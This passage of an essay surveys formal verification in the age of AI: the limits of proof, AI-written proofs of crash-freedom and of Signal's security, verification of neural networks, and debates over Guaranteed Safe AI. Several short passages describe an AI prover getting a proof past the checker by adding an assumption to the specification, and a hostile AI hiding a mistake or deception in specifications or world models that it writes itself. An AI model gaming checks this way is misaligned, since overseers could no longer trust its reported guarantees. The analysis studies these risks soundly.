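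These are benchmark results, and nobody has reported a resulting accident. Tolmach and Klaus also work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard it is to do well. Still, the results affect one of the best explanations of why proof works. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can fail only if the code contains a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it. That is unlikely when people write the specification and the code somewhat independently. If a single AI writes both, one misunderstanding could produce both mistakes.

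### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, that nobody can prove that a program running on a real computer will work.

1. A mathematical proof is about abstract things, such as an algorithm or an imaginary machine whose behaviour is fixed by definition.
2. A program that people use runs on a physical machine, and what it does depends on physical causes.
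3. Only observation can show that the physical machine behaves like the imaginary one, and observation never gives certainty.

The article drew angry letters from computer scientists, some of whom objected that no serious researcher had claimed otherwise. Fetzer's conclusion seems correct, and Spectre illustrates it well, since the real processors did things that the abstract models of them left out. But the argument applies to every use of mathematics in engineering. A calculation that a bridge will stand is also about an idealised bridge, and nobody concludes that engineers should stop calculating. Testing has the same problem, because a tester has to assume that the machine will behave tomorrow as it did today.

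Proof reduces the amount that people have to trust and test. In the three distributed systems, the specification, the connecting code and the tools around the verifier were typically only a few hundred lines each, and all 16 bugs involved assumptions made in these parts. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts alone that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Without a proof, testers would also have had to search the protocols, where the hardest bugs usually are.

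Gaps in a proof are easier to find and fix when its assumptions are written down, because engineers can't test an assumption that nobody has noticed. The seL4 team listed timing as something it had left out, so other researchers knew where to look and what to build. The WPA2 proofs had no such entry for installing a key twice, and that flaw lasted for twelve years after the proof.

The record therefore only partly supports the complaint that a guarantee is no better than its assumptions. Proof removed whole classes of error from CompCert's optimiser and from the protocols of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and in most cases the remaining assumptions were easier to check than the code would have been. A proof removes most of the risk when most of the possible harm comes from the proved part, but when the harm comes from a mistaken specification, the proof may do little more than make people overconfident.

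### When people disagree about the specification

Engineers repaired many of these failures after somebody pointed them out. It helped that everybody agreed that behavior such as reusing Wi-Fi packet numbers or treating −1 as greater than 1 was wrong.

The missing requirement in IronFleet was different because its developers accepted the researchers' findings but denied that it was a bug. The specification was supposed to guarantee linearizability, which means roughly that a group of servers behaves like a single server. The researchers thought this included running each request only once, but the developers disagreed. The developers eventually added a comment to the code explaining what the specification left out. Both sides were experts and had a complete machine-checked proof, but the proof gave them no way to choose between definitions of a technical term.

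People would disagree far more about what an advanced AI system should be allowed to do. A proof could show that the system meets one group's specification, but any remaining errors would be concentrated in the part people disagree about. Testing wouldn't find them reliably either, because a tester has to know what a wrong result looks like. Developers would do better to start by proving narrow properties that hardly anybody disputes, such as that a system can send data out only through a channel that people monitor, though this wouldn't prove that the data it sends is safe.

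## How proofs written by AI change the cost

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, announced that Claude had proved, within limits, that programs built from 123 open-source libraries do not crash, a requirement hardly anybody disputes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, more than a thousand times as many as people wrote for the seL4 microkernel. Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved much subtler properties of code behind the messaging app Signal. Writing the proof used to be the most expensive part of verification, and AI has made it cheap. People still have to decide what to prove and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

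### Why nobody has to trust the author

Language models often produce arguments that sound right but aren't. In most kinds of work a person has to find the mistakes, but a proof assistant automatically rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann considers proof one of the best uses for a language model. The tedium of long, shallow deductions, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought would put people off, is no obstacle to a model.

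A model trying to prove that Bloch's faulty midpoint line, `mid = (low + high) / 2`, meets its specification might proceed as follows.

1. The model writes a proof and submits it.
2. The checker rejects it. One step works only if `low + high` is at most 2,147,483,647, and the proof hasn't established that.
3. The model looks for the missing fact. If the rest of the program never creates a list of more than a billion entries, the model can prove that first and use it to fill the gap.
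4. If the program has no such limit, the model tries extreme values and finds that the line returns −1 when both numbers are 2,147,483,647. The fault is in the code, so no proof can succeed.
5. The model changes the line to `low + (high - low) / 2` and starts again. This time the proof passes.

Specialists used to spend much of their time on the second and third steps. Donaldson writes that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing, because one small lemma may need extra machinery that they then have to work into every theorem that depends on the lemma. A model can repeat the cycle many times, and several copies can work on different lemmas at once.

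A model that got stuck at the third step could also get past it by adding to the specification an assumption that all lists are short. The checker would accept the new proof, which would be valid but would no longer rule out Bloch's bug. Whoever runs the model therefore has to stop it from changing the statement it is supposed to prove.

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing five AI agents over five weeks of evenings and weekends. The agents built a small compiler, a program that switches between tasks, and a processor design that was sent for manufacture. As a fixed rule, no person reviewed the proofs. In two weeks of the mathematical work, the checker and the agents' reviews of one another caught about 255 errors, including out-of-date citations and claims that went beyond the supporting measurements. No incorrect proof got into the record.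 Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others would get the same results. The verification also covered only part of the chip. In the version submitted in August, 288 of its 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs checked in Lean, and AI agents had written the rest directly.

Models became able to do this only recently. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification specialist was surprised that Claude could complete many complex proof steps alone, though the specialist still had to act as its "project manager". Donaldson noticed a sharp improvement with the leading models of late 2025, and used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean without having used Lean before.

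### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs. For each library, programmers have written small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to part of the library. If the program crashes, the fuzzer has found a bug.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the project converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. Running a test shows whether the program survives one input, while the specification requires it to survive all of them:

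for every input x under 64 MB, the program exits normally when run on x

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that exiting normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers add to stop a program when something has gone wrong). Testing could never cover every input under 64 MB, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs also didn't require anyone to write a new specification for each library. AWS's policy checker became popular for the same reason.

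Claude wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. They are about the compiled programs, which are instructions for a RISC-V processor, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions.

Some of the libraries couldn't pass at first because they had bugs. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

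Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash. An AI company had a reason to pay for this work that ordinary users of zlib did not, which was to demonstrate its model.

The crash proofs guarantee much less, since a compression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy them. They cover 239 entry points, the places where the test programs call into the libraries, so functions that the tests never reach aren't covered. The programs also run only one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time.

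Anthropic acknowledges that few people run these libraries on RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to do similar work for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, where it is considerably harder. In the small C library that Anthropic used, the function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 RISC-V instructions, four of which are jumps to another part of the code. The x86 version that Leip's team had to deal with takes 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. A simple program on x86 also goes through about ten times as many different instructions before reaching its own code as it does on RISC-V.

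The x86 project began in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October the team had published a proof about every run of one complete program. The proof assumes one model of processor and allows the program to crash while starting up. These are large limitations, but six weeks is very little time to produce a new model of such a complicated processor and a first proof about a whole program.

### Signal, down to the machine instructions

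Google DeepMind's project set out to prove a harder kind of property. Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and its developers publish libsignal, the standard implementation of its protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved that compiled code from libsignal provides several of the protocol's guarantees.

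1. An agent drafts the specifications in Lean under human guidance.
2. A formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors, defines exactly what each instruction does.
3. A team of other agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. Lean's core checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification.

The specifications include forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means later messages become private again after an intruder loses access. The agents also proved that outsiders can't learn the secret two people agree on when they first connect, and that nobody can impersonate either of them.

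Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means they assume encryption is unbreakable and show that an attacker can't get around it. Others are computational, which means they allow the attacker to be any reasonably fast program and prove an upper limit on its chance of success, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The proof that Cremers and colleagues completed for Wi-Fi after KRACK covers only the design. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the agents verified a small program built for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. The Signal app also contains much more code, and a proof about the protocol doesn't protect someone whose phone an attacker already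 controls.

### How much cheaper proof has become

The table compares both projects with two of the best-known proofs by hand.

| Project | Program | Lines of proof | Ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 | 19 per line of C | The kernel does only what its specification allows |
| CompCert | 6,000 lines of compiler | 32,000 | 5 per line of compiler | The compiled program does what the original program says |
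| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 test entry points, as machine code | 180 million | about 33 per instruction | The program exits normally on any input under 64 MB |
| AlphaProof Code | A messaging program built from libsignal, as machine code | 6.5 million | 250 per trusted line | Messages stay secret and come from the right person |

The CompCert figures come from Donaldson, who counts everything except the compiler and the language definitions as proof. Blanchette and colleagues counted more narrowly, so they found a smaller share.

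One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer than seL4's for the same amount of C, even though Claude's prove far less. AlphaProof Code's ratio is easier to compare with seL4's 34 lines of proof per line of specification, but the trusted lines it counts also include the model of the processor.

Proof length is no longer a good measure of effort. When people wrote proofs, labour grew in proportion to the number of lines. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, or about 15,000 lines per person-year, and at that pace Claude's 180 million lines would have taken 12,000 person-years. If all 15 authors Anthropic lists had worked on nothing else for a year, they would have spent 15 person-years, less than seL4's total of 20. At the same pace, the AlphaProof Code proofs would have taken about 430 person-years by hand, compared with nine person-years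 if its nine authors had worked on them for a year.

These comparisons exaggerate the saving. They leave out the cost of computing and any staff not listed as authors, and a person would have written a shorter proof. The published line counts also differ. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines for Anthropic's project, and *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million" for AlphaProof Code, less than half the number in the technical report.

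The absence of crashes was also never the property that took the most work to prove. The automatic tool Astrée had already ruled out several kinds of failure in Airbus code, but its designers had specialised it for control software, whereas Claude worked on 123 libraries with many different purposes. Nobody had done anything like the Signal proofs by hand, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

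Even with generous allowances for all this, the labour needed to write a proof has probably fallen at least tenfold since seL4. Updating proofs when a design changes should take less labour too. Adding reply permissions to seL4 took about a person-year of new proof work. If agents can do that kind of work in days, a developer who changes a design every few months could keep its proofs up to date, as long as people can keep up with changes to the specification.

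Proof may save money in some projects. Hickey argues that a person can direct a team of AI agents only if something reliable checks their work, because nobody can read all the code they produce. Kleppmann says he would choose AI-written code with a proof over handcrafted code. If proof does save money, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt verification, and the alignment tax would be negative, as part of it was for InstructGPT.

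Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

### What people still have to write and read

AlphaProof Code's proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. An expert who spent five minutes on each line would need more than a working year to review them. The project also needed people to guide the agent that wrote specifications, while the agents that searched for proofs worked on their own.

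Some of that work needs doing only once. Leip separates the parts every proof shares, such as the checker and the model of the processor, from the statement about each particular program. Once someone has built a good model of a processor, proofs about thousands of programs can use it. But a model of an electricity grid doesn't help with drug manufacture, so a developer who wanted guarantees about AI in many fields would have to build a new world model for each.

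Models of software are also unusually easy to test. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite parts of the standard Python interpreter in Lean, line by line. The agents ran each copy on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results with the real Python before they tried to prove anything. A second agent then had to agree that the work was sound. About 16% of the interpreter has passed so far, and the work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. A team could test a model of a chip in much the same way, but not a world model that includes hospitals or power cuts, because it couldn't run those tens of thousands of times to check the model's results.

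Agents can draft the statements too, but somebody has to check them. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (about one in eight) in OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem their paper claimed. These errors occurred in mathematics, where people already agree on what most statements mean.

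Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, avoids most of this problem. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, but the hypothesis is short and mathematicians settled its meaning long ago. For most software, the statement to be proved is longer, and the few people who wrote it may be the only ones who have thought about it.

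Hickey's agents attach a simpler restatement to each specification, together with a checked proof that the full specification implies it. If the restatement is that two users can never share a key, for example, the system guarantees at least that. A reader who understands the restatement can therefore underestimate what the agents proved but not overestimate it. The restatement helps people read a specification, but not decide what to ask for. Hickey leaves that decision to people, who write their objectives in ordinary language and answer questions about them before the agents start.

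Keles argues that making proofs easy to produce also removes an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, other experts reviewed it, and people who built on the result found the bugs. Hardly anybody would have spent 20 person-years proving something trivial. Now anyone can produce a long, valid proof of a useless statement in an afternoon, and Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people who can judge specifications has grown much more slowly. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified" and have people name the exact properties they have proved, which seems a sensible rule for claims about AI systems too.

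Keles also thinks specifications get harder to write as software gets closer to its users. Engineers can state fairly precisely what a database should do, but no formula describes a good user interface. An AI assistant that talks to people about anything is among the hardest software to specify. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps least with the behaviour that alignment researchers most want to guarantee.

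### Proof after building

Before AI could write proofs, people who wanted a proof about their code usually had to plan for it from the start, as the seL4 team did. The 123 libraries had not been prepared for proof, and the Signal code was unmodified. Microsoft's engineers have rewritten SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, in Rust. According to slides from Lean (2026), the verification team verifies this code as the engineers wrote it, even while it is still changing.

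A developer can therefore write software at full speed and then prove the important parts before release, so the only delay is the time the proof takes. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage of verified software, but it also gives companies one less reason to work out a theory first, because the guarantee can come later.

Writing the specification early still has value. Hickey points out that a specification sets a requirement only if people write it before the code, and that one written afterwards only describes what the code does. The agents that copied Python had no precise definition of the language, because in practice Python is whatever the standard interpreter does. A specification drawn from existing code can easily include the code's mistakes. This hardly matters for crashes, since everybody knows in advance that a crash is wrong, but an AI system's present behaviour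 might be exactly what people should question.

Late proof also works best when repairs are small. Claude could patch a library that wrote past the end of its memory and continue. But to stop seL4 from leaking secrets through timing, researchers needed a new kernel design and new features from chip makers. If developers had spent most of their money training an AI system and then found it had the wrong goals, they might discover that no small patch would help.

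Every program in these projects was also written for a purpose, by a person or an AI, and its parts have particular jobs that a proof can follow. Nobody designed a trained network's parameters in that way.

### Provers that came out of training

AI made proofs easier to produce through train-first development. One example is AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system for mathematics. Google DeepMind (2024) describes training a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into formal statements. Nature Asia puts the number of translated statements at 80 million. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean and trained further on those the checker accepted. It got better at producing proofs that the checker accepted, without anyone writing down how to find them.

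A proof checker saves people from having to trust a finished proof, and it gives developers an automatic score they can use to train models. No program can check whether a formal specification matches what somebody wanted, so training on specifications has no equivalent score. This is a good reason to expect models to keep improving faster at proofs than at specifications.

An understanding-first project depends on trained models to write proofs with little human labor, and such models became available only after the leading companies had built very capable systems. Those companies have the best provers and can use them too. MIRI could not have used this help in 2017, when it still had time to spare. While a project waits for better provers, its competitors get further ahead.

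During an international halt to training, developers would still have the existing provers and could use them for as long as the halt lasted without making anything more dangerous. Such a halt is therefore more valuable to understanding-first researchers than it used to be, because they could now prove far more in each year of it than they could by hand.

How much people need to trust an AI depends on the job they give it. If people write the specification and the AI writes only the proof, even a hostile AI can do little harm beyond refusing to help or exploiting a fault in the checker. If the AI also writes the specification and the world model, a mistake or deception in either could pass every check. An understanding-first project would most want to delegate those two jobs, because they are now the slow ones.

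Understanding-first development would also get less understanding from AI-written proofs than it might expect. Six checkers have accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but according to Novaknown, nobody can explain why it works.

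## Whether proofs can be extended to trained neural networks

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed calculation, so people can prove facts about it, although the proof can't follow a programmer's reasoning. Automatic tools now prove modest facts about networks with up to 138 million parameters. No tool can yet do this for a whole language model, and people would still have to decide what theorem to prove about it.

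### A theorem about one picture

The commonest theorem concerns a single picture that the network already labels correctly. Suppose the picture x consists of colour values x₁, x₂ and so on, and f(x) is the label. The theorem is:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every i, then f(x′) = f(x)

In words, no picture within distance e of this one gets a different label. A typical e is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Researchers care about such small changes because they have known for more than a decade how to fool networks with changes people can't see.

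This theorem avoids one problem that Seshia and colleagues raised, which is that nobody has a formal definition of "human" to use in a proof. Someone has labelled one picture, and the theorem extends that label to nearby pictures. It doesn't cover a new photograph of the person in the picture.

### Proving it for two units

A network consists of many small units. A common kind adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Take a network with two of these units, a and b, which looks at a picture with only two pixels, x and y:

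a = max(0, x + y)
b = max(0, x − y)
score = a − b + 10

The label is "cat" if the score is above zero. In the original picture both pixels have brightness 10, so the score is 30. The aim is to prove that the label stays the same if the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 8, so x and y can each be anything from 2 to 18.

The fastest method bounds each layer's outputs in turn.

1. The sum x + y lies between 4 and 36, so a does too.
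2. The difference x − y lies between −16 and 16, so b lies between 0 and 16.
3. The score is therefore at least 4 − 16 + 10 = −2.

This proof fails even though no permitted picture changes the label. Step 3 combines the smallest a, which requires both pixels to be 2, with the largest b, which requires x to be 18. The method does not account for both units depending on the same pixels.

A better method keeps some of the connection. For the permitted pictures, b is at most (x − y)/2 + 8. Replacing b with this upper bound gives a score of at least x/2 + 3y/2 + 2, which is never below 6, so the label is safe. Many tools use a related idea, described in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), in which shapes called zonotopes represent how several values depend on the same inputs.

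An exact method splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most y, then b is zero and the score is x + y + 10. If x is greater than y, then b is x − y and the score is 2y + 10. The lowest possible score is 14 in both cases, so the straight line was still too pessimistic, but not by enough to matter.

In a deep network, each layer's bounds are calculated from the previous layer's, so the looseness often builds up until the bounds allow almost any output.

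### Why exact checking is hard

Only b needed two cases, because x + y is always positive. Each further unit whose total might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Each network in a well-known set for avoiding aircraft collisions has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a fast way to find one in every network that has one would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report by the organisers of the field's main annual contest, describes a set of test questions based on this connection.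 Their designer turned 100 logic puzzles, each with up to 100 true-or-false variables, into networks that have a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Four of the competing tools solved all 100, so a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable for the networks people want to check. The best tools first try straight-line bounds. If these are too loose, they split one unit into its two cases and try again. Many units never need splitting.

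### What the best tools can prove

The 2026 competition tested 13 tools on rented computers with strict time limits. The main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table gives some of the best results.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools tried to prove | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 68 proved, 12 false, out of 80 |
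| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turn advice across a range of situations | 139 proved, 47 false, out of 186 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Its plans stay close to the grid's electrical limits | 62 proved, 6 false, out of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 | 123 or 200 proved, out of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 proved, out of 18 |

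VGG-16 was the largest network, but transformers are more relevant to AI alignment because language models are transformers. The benchmark's designers gave its transformers few layers to keep them manageable. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 pictures, while the next best tool reported 123. But the designers had removed nearly every picture with a known counterexample, so a faulty tool that called everything safe would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, so 123 is the safer figure, though all 200 of ACT's proofs may be sound.

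Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 1,300 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the largest of these vision transformers.

These tools also require more trust than Lean does. A proof assistant's small core checks every step of a proof, but the competition accepts a tool's result that a property holds unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. One otherwise strong tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also treat networks as if they computed with exact numbers, but real networks round at every step. Jon Bentley's binary search failed because of a similar difference between mathematical and computer numbers.

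AI has made these tools easier to build. Two researchers created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code. It came within 3% of the winner's score in the main track and gave no wrong answers there.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to prove things about, but it then makes more mistakes. One classifier trained this way labelled 84% of its test pictures correctly, and a tool could prove 66% of them safe against changes of up to 2/255. Training the same design to withstand changes of 8/255 reduced those figures to 57% and 35%. That is a much larger performance tax than the 10% that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive.

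### From one picture to every prompt

A guarantee about tiny changes to one input would be of little use for a language model. People want to know, for example, that no prompt will make it help with a bioweapon. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a guarantee covering every prompt is so much harder to prove. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts made of just ten of them. A verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one.

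The same paper suggests limiting the proof to prompts that follow a strict pattern, so that a tool can analyze them together. That could work for a model that fills in forms, but not for a general assistant.

One set of questions in the competition illustrates what people can already prove about how networks classify sentences. It uses two tiny networks with 128 hidden units each, one that detects people asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers reworded each sentence in various ways and drew a box around the resulting lists, and the tools tried to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, but the property was true in only 418 of them.

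Even those 418 proofs are about boxes of numbers that a language model produced, not about meanings. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not match any sentence a person could write. Nobody proved anything about the language model itself.

Researchers have started to apply these methods inside language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the simpler networks that people use as readable stand-ins for parts of models with up to about two billion parameters. It proves limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it represents when someone replaces words with synonyms. Its tools work on one layer at a time and don't yet scale to a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million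 parameters.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

A verifier that can't try every input has to use some knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much such knowledge helps. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

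The researchers then worked out how the models did it. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They used different amounts of this explanation to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. The table shows the average results for four of their 102 proof methods.

| How the proof works | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
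|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into three parts and check fewer inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify two of the parts further | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The second method works because if a model this simple is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix them. That leaves roughly 64³ cases to consider instead of 64⁴, and the researchers reduced the computation much further by reusing intermediate results.

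Proofs that used more understanding of the model were shorter but guaranteed a lower accuracy. This was because the explanation was only approximately true, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. In models that matched the explanation more closely, proofs of the same length guaranteed a higher accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives an extreme example from another mathematical task. A proof based on one explanation of a network guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0%.

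These results give some support to the idea behind understanding-first development, that people who know how a system works can guarantee more about it with less effort. A serious obstacle was that the leftover parts of the models looked like noise. Each piece of noise was small and in practice the pieces didn't add up, but Gross and colleagues couldn't prove that they never would. When the researchers simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the noise stays small.

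An extension published in 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), shows how this gets worse in larger models. Instead of having people write an explanation for each model, it describes a general recipe that starts from an automatically trained stand-in network. The proof bounds the stand-in's error one layer at a time:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

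Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, an error in the first layer can be up to 1,024 times larger ten layers later. When the researchers tried the recipe on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, it gave meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model.

A developer could design networks with a small K, so that errors can't grow much. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a small K would also stop a language model from focusing sharply on the few words that matter, which it needs to do to follow exact procedures. So the networks that are easiest to prove things about may again be less capable.

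### The dispute over what to prove

Faster tools wouldn't solve the problem of specifying what to prove. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that people can't state the most important properties formally, or model the world well enough to prove them. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about a real situation.

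Dickson's example is a system that decides whether a DNA sequence could harm people. To prove its decisions correct, researchers would need a formal definition of harm and a model of everything the sequence might do in a human body. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that engineering offers no precedent. Engineers calculate how likely a drone is to crash or a bridge to fail, but they base these figures mostly on past results and treat them as estimates, not guarantees.

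Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe AI with Max Tegmark, argued in a long reply that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary life, and that every branch of engineering has precise models based on them. Critics answered that nobody can calculate from those laws how water freezes under pressure without looking at experiments. The critics' point seems to be the one that matters here, because even a complete theory doesn't help a verifier that can't calculate with it.

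Omohundro's reply about DNA is stronger. He wants a biosafety board, rather than a machine, to judge which sequences are harmful. The board would sign approved sequences with a secret key, and a DNA synthesiser would make only signed sequences. Engineers would then have to prove only that the synthesiser checks signatures and erases its own keys if somebody tampers with it. That proof seems achievable, but it leaves the question of harm to the board, and researchers would have to wait for approval before they could make anything new.

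The two sides also argued about the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. One critic asked how anybody could prove that a ship won't lose power. A model based on fundamental physics would be impossibly complicated, but in a circuit diagram the proof would be trivial, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro agreed that nobody can rule out physical failures, and said the aim was to prove limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do. His position is therefore closer to Dickson's than it first appears, because somebody has to estimate the probabilities that go into such a proof.

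Another critic pointed out that engineering rules work because the engineers following them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could design one that met every rule. This is a serious problem for AI, because a powerful system searching for a plan that meets a specification may find a harmful one that the specification's writers never imagined, even if the system isn't trying to cause harm. Omohundro accepts that today's engineering rules would fail under such a search, and sees this as a reason to write better ones.

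The assumptions behind Guaranteed Safe AI are hard to write down, even though other safety methods rely on assumptions too. For example, the proof for the drone controller in the competition needs a model of how a drone moves. The designers used another small neural network, which they had trained to approximate the equations of motion. The tools therefore proved that the controller is stable for a drone that moves as the second network predicts.

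This guarantee has all three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues describe: a world model, a specification and a proof. Engineers can check the world model by flying a real drone, but they couldn't run a comparable test on a model of an election or a pandemic.

### What the incompleteness result shows

Some researchers argue that the obstacle is a mathematical limit. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can approve every AI action that complies with a policy.

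The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record would do. Hasan's theorem is that for any fixed set of sound axioms, once n is large enough, nobody can prove a statement of this form:

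x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n

The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the axioms could prove such a statement for some very large n.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one, then prints the x in it.
3. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number n, and even a huge number takes few digits to write.
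4. A short program therefore prints x, so the complexity of x can't be greater than n.

The theorem is correct, but its argument doesn't use the policy. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that nobody can prove the second half of the statement once n is large enough, so nobody can prove both halves together either. This leaves open whether the first half can be proved.

Hasan's broader conclusion, that no verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity, is false for policies that a simple program can check. Suppose an answer must never contain the digit 7. A simple program can check any answer, no matter how complex, and a record of the check proves that the answer complies. This proof doesn't require proving that the answer is complex, which may be impossible.

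No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do some particular thing. But developers can choose to build only systems that they know how to verify, as Omohundro points out. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes a proof that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That result concerns the worst case, and tools regularly solve NP-complete problems, including the 100 logic puzzles in the competition.

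Hasan also allows for an AI that attaches a proof to each of its actions, which a simple program then checks. The verifier then doesn't need to handle every possible action, because the AI takes only actions it can prove safe. Such a system would lose some performance, because it would have to give up safe actions that it couldn't prove safe.

### Turning what a network learned into code

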